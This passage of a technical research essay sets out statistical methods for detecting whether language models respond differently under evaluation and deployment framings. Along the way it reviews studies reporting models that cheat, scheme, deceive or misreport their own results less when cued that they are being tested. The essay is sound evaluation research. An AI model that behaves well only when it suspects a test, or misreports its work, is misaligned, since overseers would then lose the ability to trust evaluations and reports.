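A more useful null hypothesis would allow for harmless changes of wording. Acharyya and colleagues propose one for yes-or-no questions. The evaluator collects responses to several rewordings that should be equivalent, and reports a difference only if the new prompt's rate of "yes" is far enough from the nearest rate among the rewordings. With full responses, an evaluator could measure the energy distances among several deployment frames and test whether the evaluation frame is farther from them than they are from one another. Such tests have less power, as API-TAIL's results for the kernel test suggest, because a threshold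 that allows for every harmless wording may also be too high to detect a modest effect of the evaluation cue.

An evaluator who adds up the distances for all tasks can also miss an effect on only a few of them. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) addresses the same problem in testing companies that resell access to models. It tests each prompt separately and combines the p-values with the Cauchy combination test, which gives a lot of weight to very small p-values. If one of 20 tasks has a p-value of 0.001 and the others are all 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.02.

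One reason for testing prompts separately is that a dishonest reseller may recognise some of the audit's prompts and send only those to the advertised model. Any audit that compares two versions of a model on test-like prompts faces the same difficulty if the model recognises the test. If the new version behaves worse only in deployment, even a very powerful test will find no change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls such evaluation awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument".

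## How the choice of prompts can create a difference by itself

If an evaluator pools a model's answers to a benchmark and tests them against a pool of its logged answers to users, the test will almost certainly detect a difference, given enough data. This would happen even if the frame had no effect on the model, because benchmark prompts and user prompts differ in content.

### Splitting the difference in two

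Let π_E(t) be the share of task t among the evaluation prompts and π_D(t) its share among the deployment prompts. Let μ_E(t) and μ_D(t) be the mean embeddings, in the kernel sense, of the model's responses to task t in the two frames. The mean embedding of each pool is then a weighted average:

μ_E = Σₜ π_E(t) μ_E(t)
μ_D = Σₜ π_D(t) μ_D(t)

Now subtract the second from the first, and add and subtract Σₜ π_E(t) μ_D(t), which represents the responses that the model would give to the evaluation tasks in the deployment frame. The result is

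μ_E − μ_D = F + M
F = Σₜ π_E(t) [μ_E(t) − μ_D(t)]
M = Σₜ [π_E(t) − π_D(t)] μ_D(t)

F is the frame effect averaged over the evaluation tasks. M is the difference in prompt mix times the ordinary responses, meaning those in the deployment frame. The evaluator wants to know about F, but the test only estimates the size of the sum:

MMD² = |F + M|² = |F|² + |M|² + 2⟨F, M⟩

In *Counterfactual Mean Embeddings*, Muandet, Kanagawa and colleagues (2018) call distributions like the one in the middle term "counterfactual" because nobody has observed those responses. They measure how a treatment changes the whole distribution of outcomes by computing the MMD to a counterfactual distribution.

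An evaluator could also average the frame effect over the deployment tasks and multiply the difference in mix by the responses in the evaluation frame. The sum is the same, but the two parts can change. Suppose coding is 60% of the evaluation tasks and 20% of the deployment tasks, and the rest are chat. If the frame changes only the chat answers, its average effect over the deployment tasks is twice that over the evaluation tasks. Deployment weights make more sense for measuring how much the frame matters for the requests users make.

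### A false alarm from the mix

Take those shares of coding, let all the other tasks be chat, and suppose that the frame has no effect at all. F is then zero. The shares differ by +0.4 for coding and −0.4 for chat, so M = 0.4(μ_coding − μ_chat) and

MMD² = 0.4² |μ_coding − μ_chat|² = 0.16 × MMD²(coding, chat)

By the mixture formula given earlier, if an evaluation frame replaces 10% of the responses on identical tasks, the resulting MMD² is only 0.01 times the MMD² between the new responses and the old. If the two underlying distances are equal, the harmless difference in prompt mix produces a statistic 16 times as large as this change in behaviour does, and the frame would have to replace 40% of the responses to match it. In practice the gap is probably larger, because code differs more from chat than an answer with a warning differs from the same answer without one.

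If the energy distance between coding and chat responses is 0.3, for example, the mix contributes 0.048. With 1,000 independent responses per frame and embeddings of length 1, the standard deviation of the statistic under the null hypothesis is at most about 0.004, by the large-sample formula. The evaluator would almost certainly get an alarm. Drawing more tasks would not help, because the mix would still be 60% against 20%.

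Matching the share of coding prompts would not remove M completely, because the sum runs over individual tasks. Two sets that are both 20% coding can still differ if the coding prompts in one are hard debugging problems and those in the other are one-line questions.

Differences of this size occur in carefully assembled data. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 evaluation transcripts and 333 deployment transcripts to measure how well models tell them apart. Agent transcripts made up 24% of the evaluation set and 44% of the deployment set. In a comparison of responses, that imbalance alone would contribute about 0.04 times the MMD² between agent and chat transcripts.

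### A real effect that disappears

F and M can also point in opposite directions. In an example with the same mix, a judge records only whether each response contains a warning. In the deployment frame, the model warns in 10% of coding answers and 60% of chat answers.

| | Coding answers with a warning | Chat answers with a warning | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment frame (20% coding) | 10% | 60% | 50% |
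| Evaluation frame (60% coding), no frame effect | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Evaluation frame (60% coding), 20 points more warnings | 30% | 80% | 50% |

In the last row, the evaluation frame makes the model warn more often on both kinds of task, but the evaluation set has more coding tasks, where warnings are rare. The frame raises the overall warning rate by 20 points and the larger share of coding tasks lowers it by 20, so the energy distance is zero. A test on these labels would miss this model's reaction to the frame, even though it would flag the model that ignores the frame.

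Like the cancellation between tasks described earlier, this is a bigger risk with a judge's categories than with embeddings of the full text.

Li and colleagues found that requests and responses had opposite effects on how much real coding conversations looked like tests. They took users' conversations with six models, cut each one to the first request and the first response, and asked judge models whether it came from an evaluation. Conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 got the lowest average score, 0.57, compared with 0.72 for GPT-5.4. When the judges instead saw their own responses to the same requests, the order reversed, with 0.49 for the requests to Opus and 0.41 for those to GPT-5.4. The requests therefore raised Opus's score by about 0.08 relative to GPT-5.4's, while its style of response lowered it by about 0.23.

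### How evaluation prompts come to differ

Evaluation and deployment prompts differ most obviously in topic. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) mapped 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks to 1,016 US occupations and found that agent development centres on programming, while human work and its economic value are concentrated in other fields.

Deployment also has no single mix of prompts to match. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that, in traffic with task labels, MiniMax's models received mostly creative-writing tasks and Kimi's mostly content marketing. The mix for one model changes too. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) compared samples of 1,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, using MAUVE, a measure that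 falls towards 0 as two sets of texts diverge. It averaged 0.54 between earlier and later prompts and 0.05 between prompts from different places. Before comparing evaluation with deployment, an evaluator could run the test on responses from two months of deployment to see how large a difference arises without any evaluation.

Evaluators also prefer difficult prompts. In its system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI reports results on production conversations that it chose because existing models had not handled them ideally, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Such prompts can help find failures, but they are poor predictors of how a model will behave in deployment. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared difficult prompts with a uniform sample of real conversations in which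 a newer model rewrote the last response. In 13 cases, the rate of some misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The uniform sample correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while the difficult prompts did so in 7, about the same as random guessing.

Selecting tasks by past failures can create a misleading difference between frames even if both use the same tasks. Suppose a model fails each of 1,000 tasks 10% of the time in either frame. The evaluator keeps the 100 or so tasks whose logged deployment response failed and reruns them in the evaluation frame. The failure rate on these tasks is 100% in the deployment logs but about 10% in the evaluation. Drawing new responses in both frames removes this difference.

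Picking prompts after seeing the results causes a similar problem. An evaluator who tests 20 tasks separately at the 0.05 threshold, using independent data, has up to a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the frame has no effect. Reporting only the task with the smallest p-value would hide the other 19 tests. Testing that task again on new responses would give a valid p-value.

A prompt's format affects the form of the response. A multiple-choice question gets a letter and a user's question may get several paragraphs, so almost any text distance will separate the two sets of responses. Format is also a cue that the prompt is a test, so it is hard to assign to either the task or the frame. For this comparison it is safer to count format as part of the task, because a model should answer in the form the question requires.

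Evaluation and deployment prompts usually differ in length and language as well. In the data Devbunova (2026) collected for *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, the median benchmark question had 248 characters and the median first message from a user had 113. For long-running agents, OpenAI recommends evaluations with runs as long as those in real deployment. Users write in many languages, but *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports that the earlier studies it reviews used only English.

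Many benchmark questions stand alone, while a user's request may come after a long conversation. Replaying real conversations reduces this difference, but another model may have written the earlier turns. Li and colleagues found that the identity of that model explained 11.25% of the variance in how much deployment transcripts looked like evaluations. When they had the judge model rewrite the last one to nine messages, the share stayed between 8.4% and 11.3%, so replacing only the recent turns does not remove the original model's influence.

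System prompts and tools are harder to copy. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company's internal platform where 12% of requests include tools. Those tools are live systems that belong to other teams, so calling them from a benchmark would have real side effects, but leaving them out changes the request. Wang and colleagues found that even the surrounding instructions can matter when they added an agent framework's prompt.

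Finally, a model may have seen a public benchmark during training and recall an answer instead of working it out, which changes the response even if the model doesn't recognize the test. Remembering the benchmark can also lead the model to recognize that it is being tested. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models whether prompts came from an evaluation and had a larger model classify their reasons. For models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, format and artificial-looking details made up more than 90% of the reasons. At around 12 billion parameters, that share fell to about 60%, while remembering a benchmark and reasoning about the prompt's purpose together rose to about 35%. The stated reasons may not be the real ones, and these models are far smaller than the leading ones. But if the trend continues,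 changing a benchmark's layout will do less to disguise it from larger models.

### Differences in the served model

So far the model and its settings have been the same in both frames. If they differ, the difference becomes part of F, and matching the tasks does not remove it. Developers have sometimes tested one version of a model and released another. In December 2024, thezvi pointed out in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that OpenAI's published test results for o1 seemed to come from a different version of the model.

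Williams and colleagues forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour by having it continue conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment. Their largest error was for a kind of cheating they call calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the rate in deployment was 35.2. To measure how much of this error came from the serving environment, such as tools that behaved differently, they also had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment. The mix of conversations was then the same, so any remaining gap from the real rate had to come from the environment.

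The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, compared with 21 for calculator hacking. The two kinds of error sometimes partly cancelled, just as F and M can. The mix probably mattered less here than in a comparison with a benchmark, because both sets of conversations came from ChatGPT users.

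### When the signal is only format

Research on evaluation awareness has had the same problem with prompts. Many studies, including one by Heidari and colleagues, build a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to separate benchmark questions from users' messages. A probe can succeed by detecting the layout of a benchmark.

Devbunova separated the two explanations by crossing format with context, using four sets of prompts: standard benchmark questions, the opening lines of a dialogue benchmark, ordinary user messages, and user messages that a language model had rewritten as benchmark questions. Devbunova matched the standard benchmark questions and the ordinary user messages for length, then trained one probe on those two sets and another on all four, using activations from Llama 3.1 8B.

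| Prompts | Labelled "evaluation" by the first probe | Labelled "evaluation" by the second probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned to recognise format. It labelled nearly all the user messages rewritten in the benchmark layout as evaluations, and none of the dialogue lines. Rewriting users' messages in a formal academic tone without that layout had almost no effect on it.

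The second probe's result is the study's main evidence that a signal about context remains after controlling for format. But Devbunova tested the probe on held-out prompts from the same four sets, so it may have learned to recognize lines from that dialogue benchmark. It also labelled none of the prompts from two well-known safety benchmarks as evaluations, which suggests that it had not learned a general concept of being tested.

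*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* tested whether models themselves could tell evaluation from deployment, using Devbunova's prompts. Across 5,733 prompts and 32 runs with open models, the best AUC was 0.622, compared with 0.5 for guessing. An instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters had reached 0.676 on ordinary chat transcripts but scored 0.508 on these prompts.

The exact wording of the frame can matter as much as the format. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six texts that announce an evaluation and six that suggest deployment, and framed identical tasks with all 36 pairs. For each pair, Noël built a probe in four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model and correlated the probe's score with model size. The correlation was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15, ranging from −0.988 to +0.939. Three pairs that differed only in their deployment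 text gave correlations of +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82.

Four models are very few for a correlation, but the correlation again ranged from negative to positive when Noël repeated the experiment with six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo 2. In the Qwen2.5 data, the choice of model accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Adding wrapper texts made the comparison of models much more reliable, while adding tasks barely helped. These scores come from activations, so they do not show how much responses would vary. They suggest, however, that an energy test with one wording per frame could mostly measure the effect of that wording, and that a deployment text is not a neutral baseline.

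Evidence suggests that format does not explain all of the signal. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* also trained probes on original prompts and tested them on reworded versions of held-out prompts. On the reworded prompts, the Gemma model's own accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, but the probes kept an AUC of at least 0.98.

The activations still distinguished the two groups after rewording, though perhaps for reasons unrelated to evaluation. The prompts came from a standard set in which the evaluation items are artificial multiple-choice questions and the deployment items are real requests. Noël found that a classifier that only counts words separates the original versions with an AUC of 0.993. Rewording may leave many differences in subject matter that a probe can use.

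Noël's own data are somewhat better evidence, because the tasks were identical in both frames. About 27% of the variance in the probes' directions was common to all 36 pairs of wrapper texts. This common variance could come from a model recognizing that it is being evaluated, or just from the testing vocabulary that the six evaluation texts share.

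## Paired prompts that isolate the evaluation cue

An evaluator can remove differences in topic, difficulty and format by writing versions of each task that differ only in the frame. Both frames then contain the same tasks in the same proportions, so the prompt-mix term M is zero and only the frame effect F remains. The design that best suits the energy test puts each task in evaluation, deployment and neutral frames, with at least two wordings of the request in each.

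*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, by Burnat and Davidson, describes such a design for counting refusals, and most of it carries over to comparisons of whole texts. Every prompt opens with the same wrapper text except for one clause, which describes the request as "part of an internal safety evaluation", "sent by a user in a live interaction" or "a standalone request". The wrapper always has the same position and message role. If the evaluation clause were in the developer's system prompt and the deployment clause in the user's message, a difference in responses might only show that the model gives more weight to system prompts.

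### Why two frames and one wording are not enough

Suppose a model refuses 60% of requests in the evaluation frame and 40% in the deployment frame. Either the evaluation label raised the refusal rate or the deployment label lowered it. To tell which, an evaluator needs the neutral frame, which has no label, like most real requests. If the model refuses 40% of requests in the neutral frame, the evaluation makes it look more cautious than it is in ordinary use. If it refuses 60%, the evaluation score is about right and the deployment label lowered the rate.

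Even a trivial rewording can shift a model's responses, as Acharyya and colleagues found with their question about RA Fisher, so a sensitive test with enough data will reject exact equality for nearly any two prompts. To measure how far a harmless rewording shifts the responses, the evaluator can also ask for the painkiller's maximum daily dose in two ways within the same frame and compare the answers.

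The rewording must not change the substance of the request. Burnat and Davidson ask whether the two phrasings have the same intent, are equally difficult, call for the same decision to comply or refuse, and would lead a complying model to release the same content. Phrasings can easily differ in more than wording, as one of their own pairs does. One version asks at what blood alcohol concentration people are typically unsafe to drive, and the other asks which levels correlate with impaired driving, which invites a longer answer. People who check the pairs should not see the frames, which could influence their judgement.

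### The procedure for the running example

With 20 tasks, three frames and two phrasings, there are 120 prompts. Drawing 25 responses to each keeps the number of responses at 1,000 per frame, for a total of 3,000. The evaluator then works through these steps:

1. Write two phrasings of each task, have people check that they are equivalent, and replace any pair that fails.
2. Write the frame clauses at similar lengths and put them in the same position and message role.
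3. Before sampling, record the model version, temperature, number of responses, distance, masking rule, main comparison and threshold. The main comparison here is evaluation against deployment.
4. Send the 3,000 requests in random order, each in a fresh context.
5. Mask any mention of the frame in the responses, embed them, and compute the Euclidean distances.
6. For each of the 40 phrasings, compute the energy distance between its 25 evaluation responses and its 25 deployment responses. Add up the 40 values to get T.
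7. Shuffle the evaluation and deployment labels among the 50 responses to each phrasing and compute the sum again. Do this 999 times.
8. Report p = (1 + number of shuffled sums at least as large as T) / 1,000.

Step 7 shuffles within phrasings, rather than within whole tasks, to keep the two phrasings balanced between the frames.

The same steps work for comparing either frame with the neutral one. An evaluator who would count a significant result in any of the three comparisons as a finding should lower the threshold for each from 0.05 to about 0.017.

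All responses should come from one temperature. Burnat and Davidson drew seven responses to each prompt, one at temperature 0 and three each at 0.4 and 0.8. That is a reasonable way to check whether a refusal rate depends on temperature, but the seven responses do not come from one distribution, so an energy test would have to shuffle labels only among responses at the same temperature. Responses at temperature 0 would add little, because the model gives nearly the same text every time.

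### Comparing the frame with a change of wording

A small p-value from this procedure means that the frame clause changes the responses to at least some prompts. To find out whether it changes them more than a paraphrase does, the evaluator can use the four evaluation and deployment prompts for each task. With A and B for the two phrasings, the painkiller question might give these energy distances:

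| Prompts compared | What differs | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation A and deployment A | Frame | 0.05 |
| Evaluation B and deployment B | Frame | 0.04 |
| Evaluation A and evaluation B | Phrasing | 0.01 |
| Deployment A and deployment B | Phrasing | 0.02 |

The average is 0.045 for a change of frame and 0.015 for a change of phrasing, so the excess, G, is 0.03. The estimates should be unbiased so that differences in bias do not affect the comparison.

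The evaluator can get a p-value for G by randomly reversing its sign. Swapping the labels of the "evaluation B" and "deployment A" responses turns the two pairs that differed in frame into pairs that differ in phrasing, and vice versa, so G changes sign. If changing the frame is no different from any other rewording, G is equally likely to be positive or negative. The evaluator can therefore reverse the sign of G on each task with probability one half, add up the results over the 20 tasks, and repeat this many times. The p-value is the fraction of these totals that are at least as large as the observed one. If G has the same size on every task and is positive on 15 of the 20, p is about 0.02.

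This test treats each task as one observation, so extra responses help only by making each G less noisy. The result also depends on the choice of paraphrases. If they are nearly identical, any added clause will shift the responses more than the paraphrasing does, while a pair like the one about blood alcohol could hide a real effect of the frame. The two edits are also not quite the same kind, because the paraphrases change the request itself and the frame clause adds information about where it came from.

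A closer match is to write several clauses for each frame, such as "part of a benchmark" and "one item in a model test". Suppose each clause shifts the mean embedding by an amount common to its frame plus an independent amount of its own, which averages zero over possible clauses. Let w be the expected energy distance between two clauses of the same frame, averaged over the two frames. Then

expected distance between frames = distance due to the common shift + w

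Subtracting the within-frame distance from the between-frame distance leaves the part that does not depend on the particular clause. If responses are 0.045 apart between frames and 0.03 apart between clauses of the same frame, only 0.015 is due to evaluation itself, or at least to whatever the evaluation clauses have in common.

In Noël's results, changing only the deployment text could reverse a trend, which suggests that w may be large. Giving different tasks different clauses from a long list requires no extra responses and stops one odd clause from determining the result. Burnat and Davidson recommend randomising and regularly refreshing the clauses because a developer could train a model to ignore the clauses on a fixed, public list while it still reacts to others.

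### The evaluation-context divergence pilot

Burnat and Davidson tested their design on 20 tasks, ranging from requests for malware to a plot summary of *Pride and Prejudice*. Two phrasings, three frames and seven responses per prompt gave 840 responses per checkpoint (a saved version of a model). They tested five instruction-tuned checkpoints and one base checkpoint, which had not been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. A Qwen model then classified each response as a refusal, harmful compliance, a continuation of the prompt as if it were a template, or off topic. It saw the request and the response but not the frame.

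The table gives the differences in percentage points. The comparison of evaluation with neutral follows from the other two refusal columns.

| Checkpoint | Refusals: evaluation − neutral | Refusals: deployment − neutral | Refusals: evaluation − deployment | Harmful compliance: evaluation − deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | +11.8 | +7.5 | +4.3 | −3.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B base | 0.0 | +10.7 | −10.7 | +5.7 |
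| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | −3.6 | +11.4 | −15.0 | +12.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | −3.2 | +5.7 | −8.9 | +9.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +5.0 | +24.6 | −19.6 | +17.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −3.2 | +3.9 | −7.1 | 0.0 |

Only the instruction-tuned OLMo model refused more in the evaluation frame than in the deployment frame, and that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.141). It did refuse significantly more in the evaluation frame than in the neutral frame (p = 0.007). The other five checkpoints refused more in the deployment frame than in the evaluation frame, and the difference was significant for Mistral, Llama 8B and the OLMo base model.

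For the five checkpoints that refused more in deployment, the evaluation clause left the refusal rate within 5 points of neutral, and the deployment clause accounts for more than half of the gap. The pilot therefore fits better with the idea that these models refuse more when told that a live user sent the request than with the idea that they refuse less when told about an evaluation. Without the neutral frame, a study could easily have reported the second explanation.

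The OLMo result is also less reliable than its p-values suggest. The instruction-tuned model continued the prompt as a template in 45.0% of its responses in the neutral frame and 36.8% in the evaluation frame, a fall of 8.2 points that offsets most of the 11.8-point rise in refusals. On the tasks that leaned towards harm, about half of its responses were empty, and the judge had instructions to count empty responses as refusals. Some of the apparent caution may therefore reflect whether the model engaged with the prompt at all.

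For harmful compliance, the difference between evaluation and deployment had p = 0.024. But 14 of the 20 tasks showed no difference, so the result depends on the other six, which all differed in the same direction. A test that swaps the evaluation and deployment labels for whole tasks would give p = 2/64, or about 0.031, the lowest value possible with six informative tasks. One task produced 29 of the model's 48 harmful responses.

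The choice of judge mattered even more. Burnat and Davidson had Llama Guard, a safety classifier from a different family, relabel all 5,040 responses. The two judges' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), ranged from −0.24 for Llama 70B to 0.42 for the instruction-tuned OLMo. The judges were labelling different things. Llama Guard marked some refusals as unsafe because they named the dangerous topic, while Qwen counted general explanations as harmful compliance.

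With Llama Guard's labels, the instruction-tuned OLMo's rate of harmful responses was still 2.5 points lower in the evaluation frame than in deployment, but most of the contrast between model families disappeared. The effect of the evaluation frame on harmful compliance differed significantly from OLMo's in three of the four other instruction-tuned models with Qwen's labels, but only in Llama 8B with Llama Guard's.

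As a secondary outcome, the protocol also measures the cosine distance between paired responses from different frames. This is only the between-frame part of an energy distance, so it means little without the distances within each frame.

Burnat and Davidson deferred the comparison between the frame effect and the paraphrase effect, so the pilot does not establish that the frame matters more than ordinary rewording. The clause "internal safety evaluation" also mentions safety as well as a test, and a model might refuse more because of the word "safety" alone. Testing evaluation and deployment clauses, each with and without a mention of safety, would separate the two effects.

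They used the pilot to forecast how much data a larger study would need for 80% power at the 0.05 threshold. Their method uses pairs of responses in which one is, say, a refusal and the other isn't. For refusals, the required number was 103 for evaluation against neutral, 274 for deployment against neutral, and 884 for evaluation against deployment. For harmful compliance in evaluation against deployment, it was 439. The paper calls these numbers trials in one place and compares them with a planned 480 tasks in another, which is consistent if each task supplies one pair of responses.

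On that reading, 480 tasks would be enough for every comparison except the one most people would want, which is refusals under evaluation versus deployment prompts. The forecasts are also uncertain because they are based on a 20-task pilot. The required number of tasks grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference, so if the true difference were 3 points instead of 4.3, it would rise from 884 to about 1,800.

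### Rewriting test prompts to look real

An evaluator can remove whatever makes a test prompt look like a test, rather than add a label. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025) started with 371 role-play scenarios that tempt the model to lie, such as explaining a missed deadline to a strict manager. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote seven more natural versions of each. A probe on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B scored how much each version resembled a deployment prompt, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring version if it scored higher than the original. Six models answered the original and rewritten prompts, and judge models labelled each answer honest, deceptive or a refusal.

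On average, deceptive answers fell by about 25 percentage points after rewriting, while honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13. Deception fell most for Llama 3.3 70B (39 points) and least for GPT-OSS 20B (3 points, not statistically significant). This is the opposite of the usual worry that models behave better in tests, and it seems inconsistent with the paper's opening claim that benchmarks often overestimate trustworthiness.

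However, the rewriting changed the task as well as the frame. One original prompt casts the model as an employee who wants to spread false rumours about a colleague called Emily, then gives it a line of dialogue to answer. In the rewrite, a user who is competing with Emily asks how to reinforce negative perceptions of her. Playing a liar in a story is different from helping a real person to lie, and a model could reasonably do the first and refuse the second even if it could not recognise an evaluation. This pair would therefore fail the equivalence questions in the pilot.

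Xiong and colleagues included a control that altered sentences at random. The probe classed 15.1% of these altered prompts as deployment-like, compared with 14.8% of the originals and 26.4% of the chosen rewrites. But the control covers only the probe's scores, so it does not show how much random rewording would have changed the models' honesty. They also found that deception fell more often where the probe score rose more, but this could be because heavier rewriting changed the task more.

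The seven rewrites of each scenario offer a better comparison. If all seven turn the role-play into a request for advice, an evaluator could compare responses to the most and least deployment-like rewrites, and the change of task would be much the same for both. An energy test would also require sampling many responses to each prompt, whereas Xiong and colleagues set the temperature to 0.

### One added line and Claude Fable 5.2

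peralice's experiment is closer to a clean paired design, because the task stayed the same and the only change was one line at the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The environment was a honeypot, a setting built to tempt a model into an illicit shortcut. The line cut Fable 5.2's shortcut rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The older model's small response makes it less likely that the line simply works as an instruction not to cheat, though Fable 5.2 may be better at taking a hint.

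peralice calls the work "very tentative" and the environment obvious and "very out-of-distribution", and later softened the post's title, which had called the model paranoid. Because such runs are expensive, peralice tested only the change that had seemed most telling in earlier work on other models. All the runs also come from one environment. However many there were, they cannot show how the effect varies from task to task, and there was no neutral line of the same length to show what an irrelevant addition does.

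Choosing another environment might have hidden the effect. On peralice's own benchmark, Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most environments, and only two had a substantial number of cheating runs. A label cannot lower a rate that is already near zero, so a paired study needs tasks on which the model sometimes misbehaves without the label.

According to the post, the grader marked some runs as cheating that peralice at first thought were false positives, because the model's description of its solution looked fine. But the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. An energy test on the agent's final messages could have missed this too, so the evaluator should also compare the code and the actions.

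The size of the drop matters because, as cheema notes, Anthropic's constitution for Claude says the model should behave "consistently, whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". This gives evaluators of Claude models good grounds for the null hypothesis that a line about a benchmark should make no difference.

### Explicit labels and subtle cues

The main objection to all these labels is that real evaluations seldom include one. The model has to infer that it is being tested from hints such as a contrived scenario, a suspiciously tidy file or the style of the request. It might react strongly to a label and not at all to such hints, or discount the label and react only to the hints.

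There is good evidence that a model's belief about whether it is being evaluated can differ from the label in its prompt. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) called labels in system prompts highly artificial and used writing style as the cue instead. They had GPT-5 write 100 pairs of paragraphs, each with one in the style of an AI researcher, using technical terms and citations, and one in the style of an ordinary user. They attached these paragraphs at random to programming questions and asked models whether they were being evaluated or talking to a real user.

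Models whose system prompt said that they were deployed still answered "evaluation" 15% to 55% of the time. The rates were similar or higher with a neutral, empty system prompt. The researcher style alone raised the rate by 13 to 27 percentage points. Versions of models that reason before answering chose "evaluation" 9 to 31 percentage points more often than versions that don't, even though the system prompt said they were helping a real user. In their reasoning, they mentioned clues such as "textbook comprehensiveness".

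A simple model shows what this does to an energy test. Suppose a model treats the prompt as a test with probability q_E in the evaluation frame and q_D in the deployment frame. Let S be its response distribution when it suspects a test and U its distribution when it doesn't. The responses in each frame are then a mixture of S and U, and

D(evaluation, deployment) = (q_E − q_D)² D(S, U)

If the labels move the probability from 0.35 to 0.85, the energy distance is a quarter of what it would be if they worked perfectly. If a change of writing style moves the probability by 0.2, the distance is only 4% of that full value. A model could therefore behave very differently when it suspects a test and still show almost no difference between frames. The answers Baek and colleagues collected are only a rough guide to these probabilities, because a model that is asked whether it is in an evaluation may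 think about this more than it would while working.

Explicit labels are still useful because the evaluator knows exactly what changed and can add the label to any task without rewriting it. A strong reaction, such as Fable 5.2's, is worth knowing about however the model responds to subtler hints. A weak reaction gives little reassurance, since the model may have ignored the label or treated every frame as a possible test.

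The evaluator can also use the paired design to test subtler cues. One could start with a real user's request and add placeholder names, then an unusually tidy set of files, then a visible grading script, and compare each addition with an equally large but irrelevant change. If the energy distance grows as the cues get stronger and the irrelevant changes have little effect, wording is a poor explanation for the difference. Each cue must leave the task unchanged, however, and a grading script may not, because it tells an agent what counts as success. A careful agent might use that information even if it did not care about being tested.

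Evaluators can also make the test itself more realistic. In *AutoHoney*, Google DeepMind researchers placed honeypots in four production codebases. They gave models goals that conflicted with their instructions, some as arbitrary as promoting mechanical pencils, and looked for scheming, meaning covert action in pursuit of such a goal. Recognising the evaluation usually suppressed scheming, but some models schemed anyway. A realistic codebase can serve as the deployment condition without a prompt that labels it as deployment. To measure the effect of the evaluation cue, the evaluator would still have to run the same honeypots with a sign of testing added.

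The evaluator can check whether any cue works by sending the same prompts in fresh contexts, after collecting the responses, and asking the model whether each looks like a test. If the model answers "yes" for 50% of prompts in the evaluation frame and 45% in the deployment frame, the cue has probably failed. A large p-value from the energy test is then weak evidence that the model behaves the same when it classifies a prompt as a likely test.

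## Comparing evaluation records with real deployment records

An evaluator can hold the task fixed by writing every task in both frames, but not when working from existing records. Suppose the evaluator has 1,000 stored evaluation prompts and 1,000 real user requests, each with a response from the same model, and no request appears in both sets. A test on the pooled responses would confuse the effect of the frame with the effect of the difference in tasks. The evaluator has to compare responses to similar tasks instead.

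### The conditional null hypothesis

Let v be a description of the task that leaves out the frame, such as "asks for the maximum dose of a common drug, in English, with no earlier turns". The null hypothesis is now

P(y | v, evaluation) = P(y | v, deployment)

for every response y and every description v in the records. A test of this hypothesis is called a conditional two-sample test. Lee, Cha and Kim (2026), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, give algorithmic fairness as another use, where the question is whether a model treats two groups of people differently after allowing for other differences between them.

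Different tasks can share a description. If π_E(t | v) is the share of task t among the evaluation records with description v, then

P(y | v, evaluation) = Σₜ π_E(t | v) P(y | t, evaluation frame)

and likewise for deployment. The null hypothesis can therefore be false even if the frame has no effect. If the evaluation's dose questions concern patients with liver disease and the users' questions concern headaches, the model should answer them differently. A conditional test removes only those differences in mix that the description captures.

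The description should cover anything that affects the response and might differ between the two sets, such as subject, difficulty, language, length, tools and the number of earlier turns. It should also include the date, because Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more within one model's deployment than between successive deployments, although system prompt updates may explain some of this.

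The person or model writing the descriptions should see the request but not the response. Otherwise the description might reflect that the response lacks a warning, and the evaluator would then compare responses without warnings only with each other.

### Overlap, and how a description can destroy it

Overlap means that both sets of records contain comparable tasks. Formally, it requires 0 < e(v) < 1 for every v, where the propensity score e(v) is the probability that a record with description v in the combined data comes from the evaluation set. Moskvichev, Chau and Sejdinovic (2026), in *Measuring Differences between Conditional Distributions using Kernel Embeddings*, note that overlap fails when participants are split between two experiments strictly by some characteristic, because no participant in one experiment then has a counterpart in the other.

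A description that reveals the frame has the same effect. If v includes "names a benchmark", every record with that description comes from the evaluation set, so there are no deployment responses to compare with theirs.

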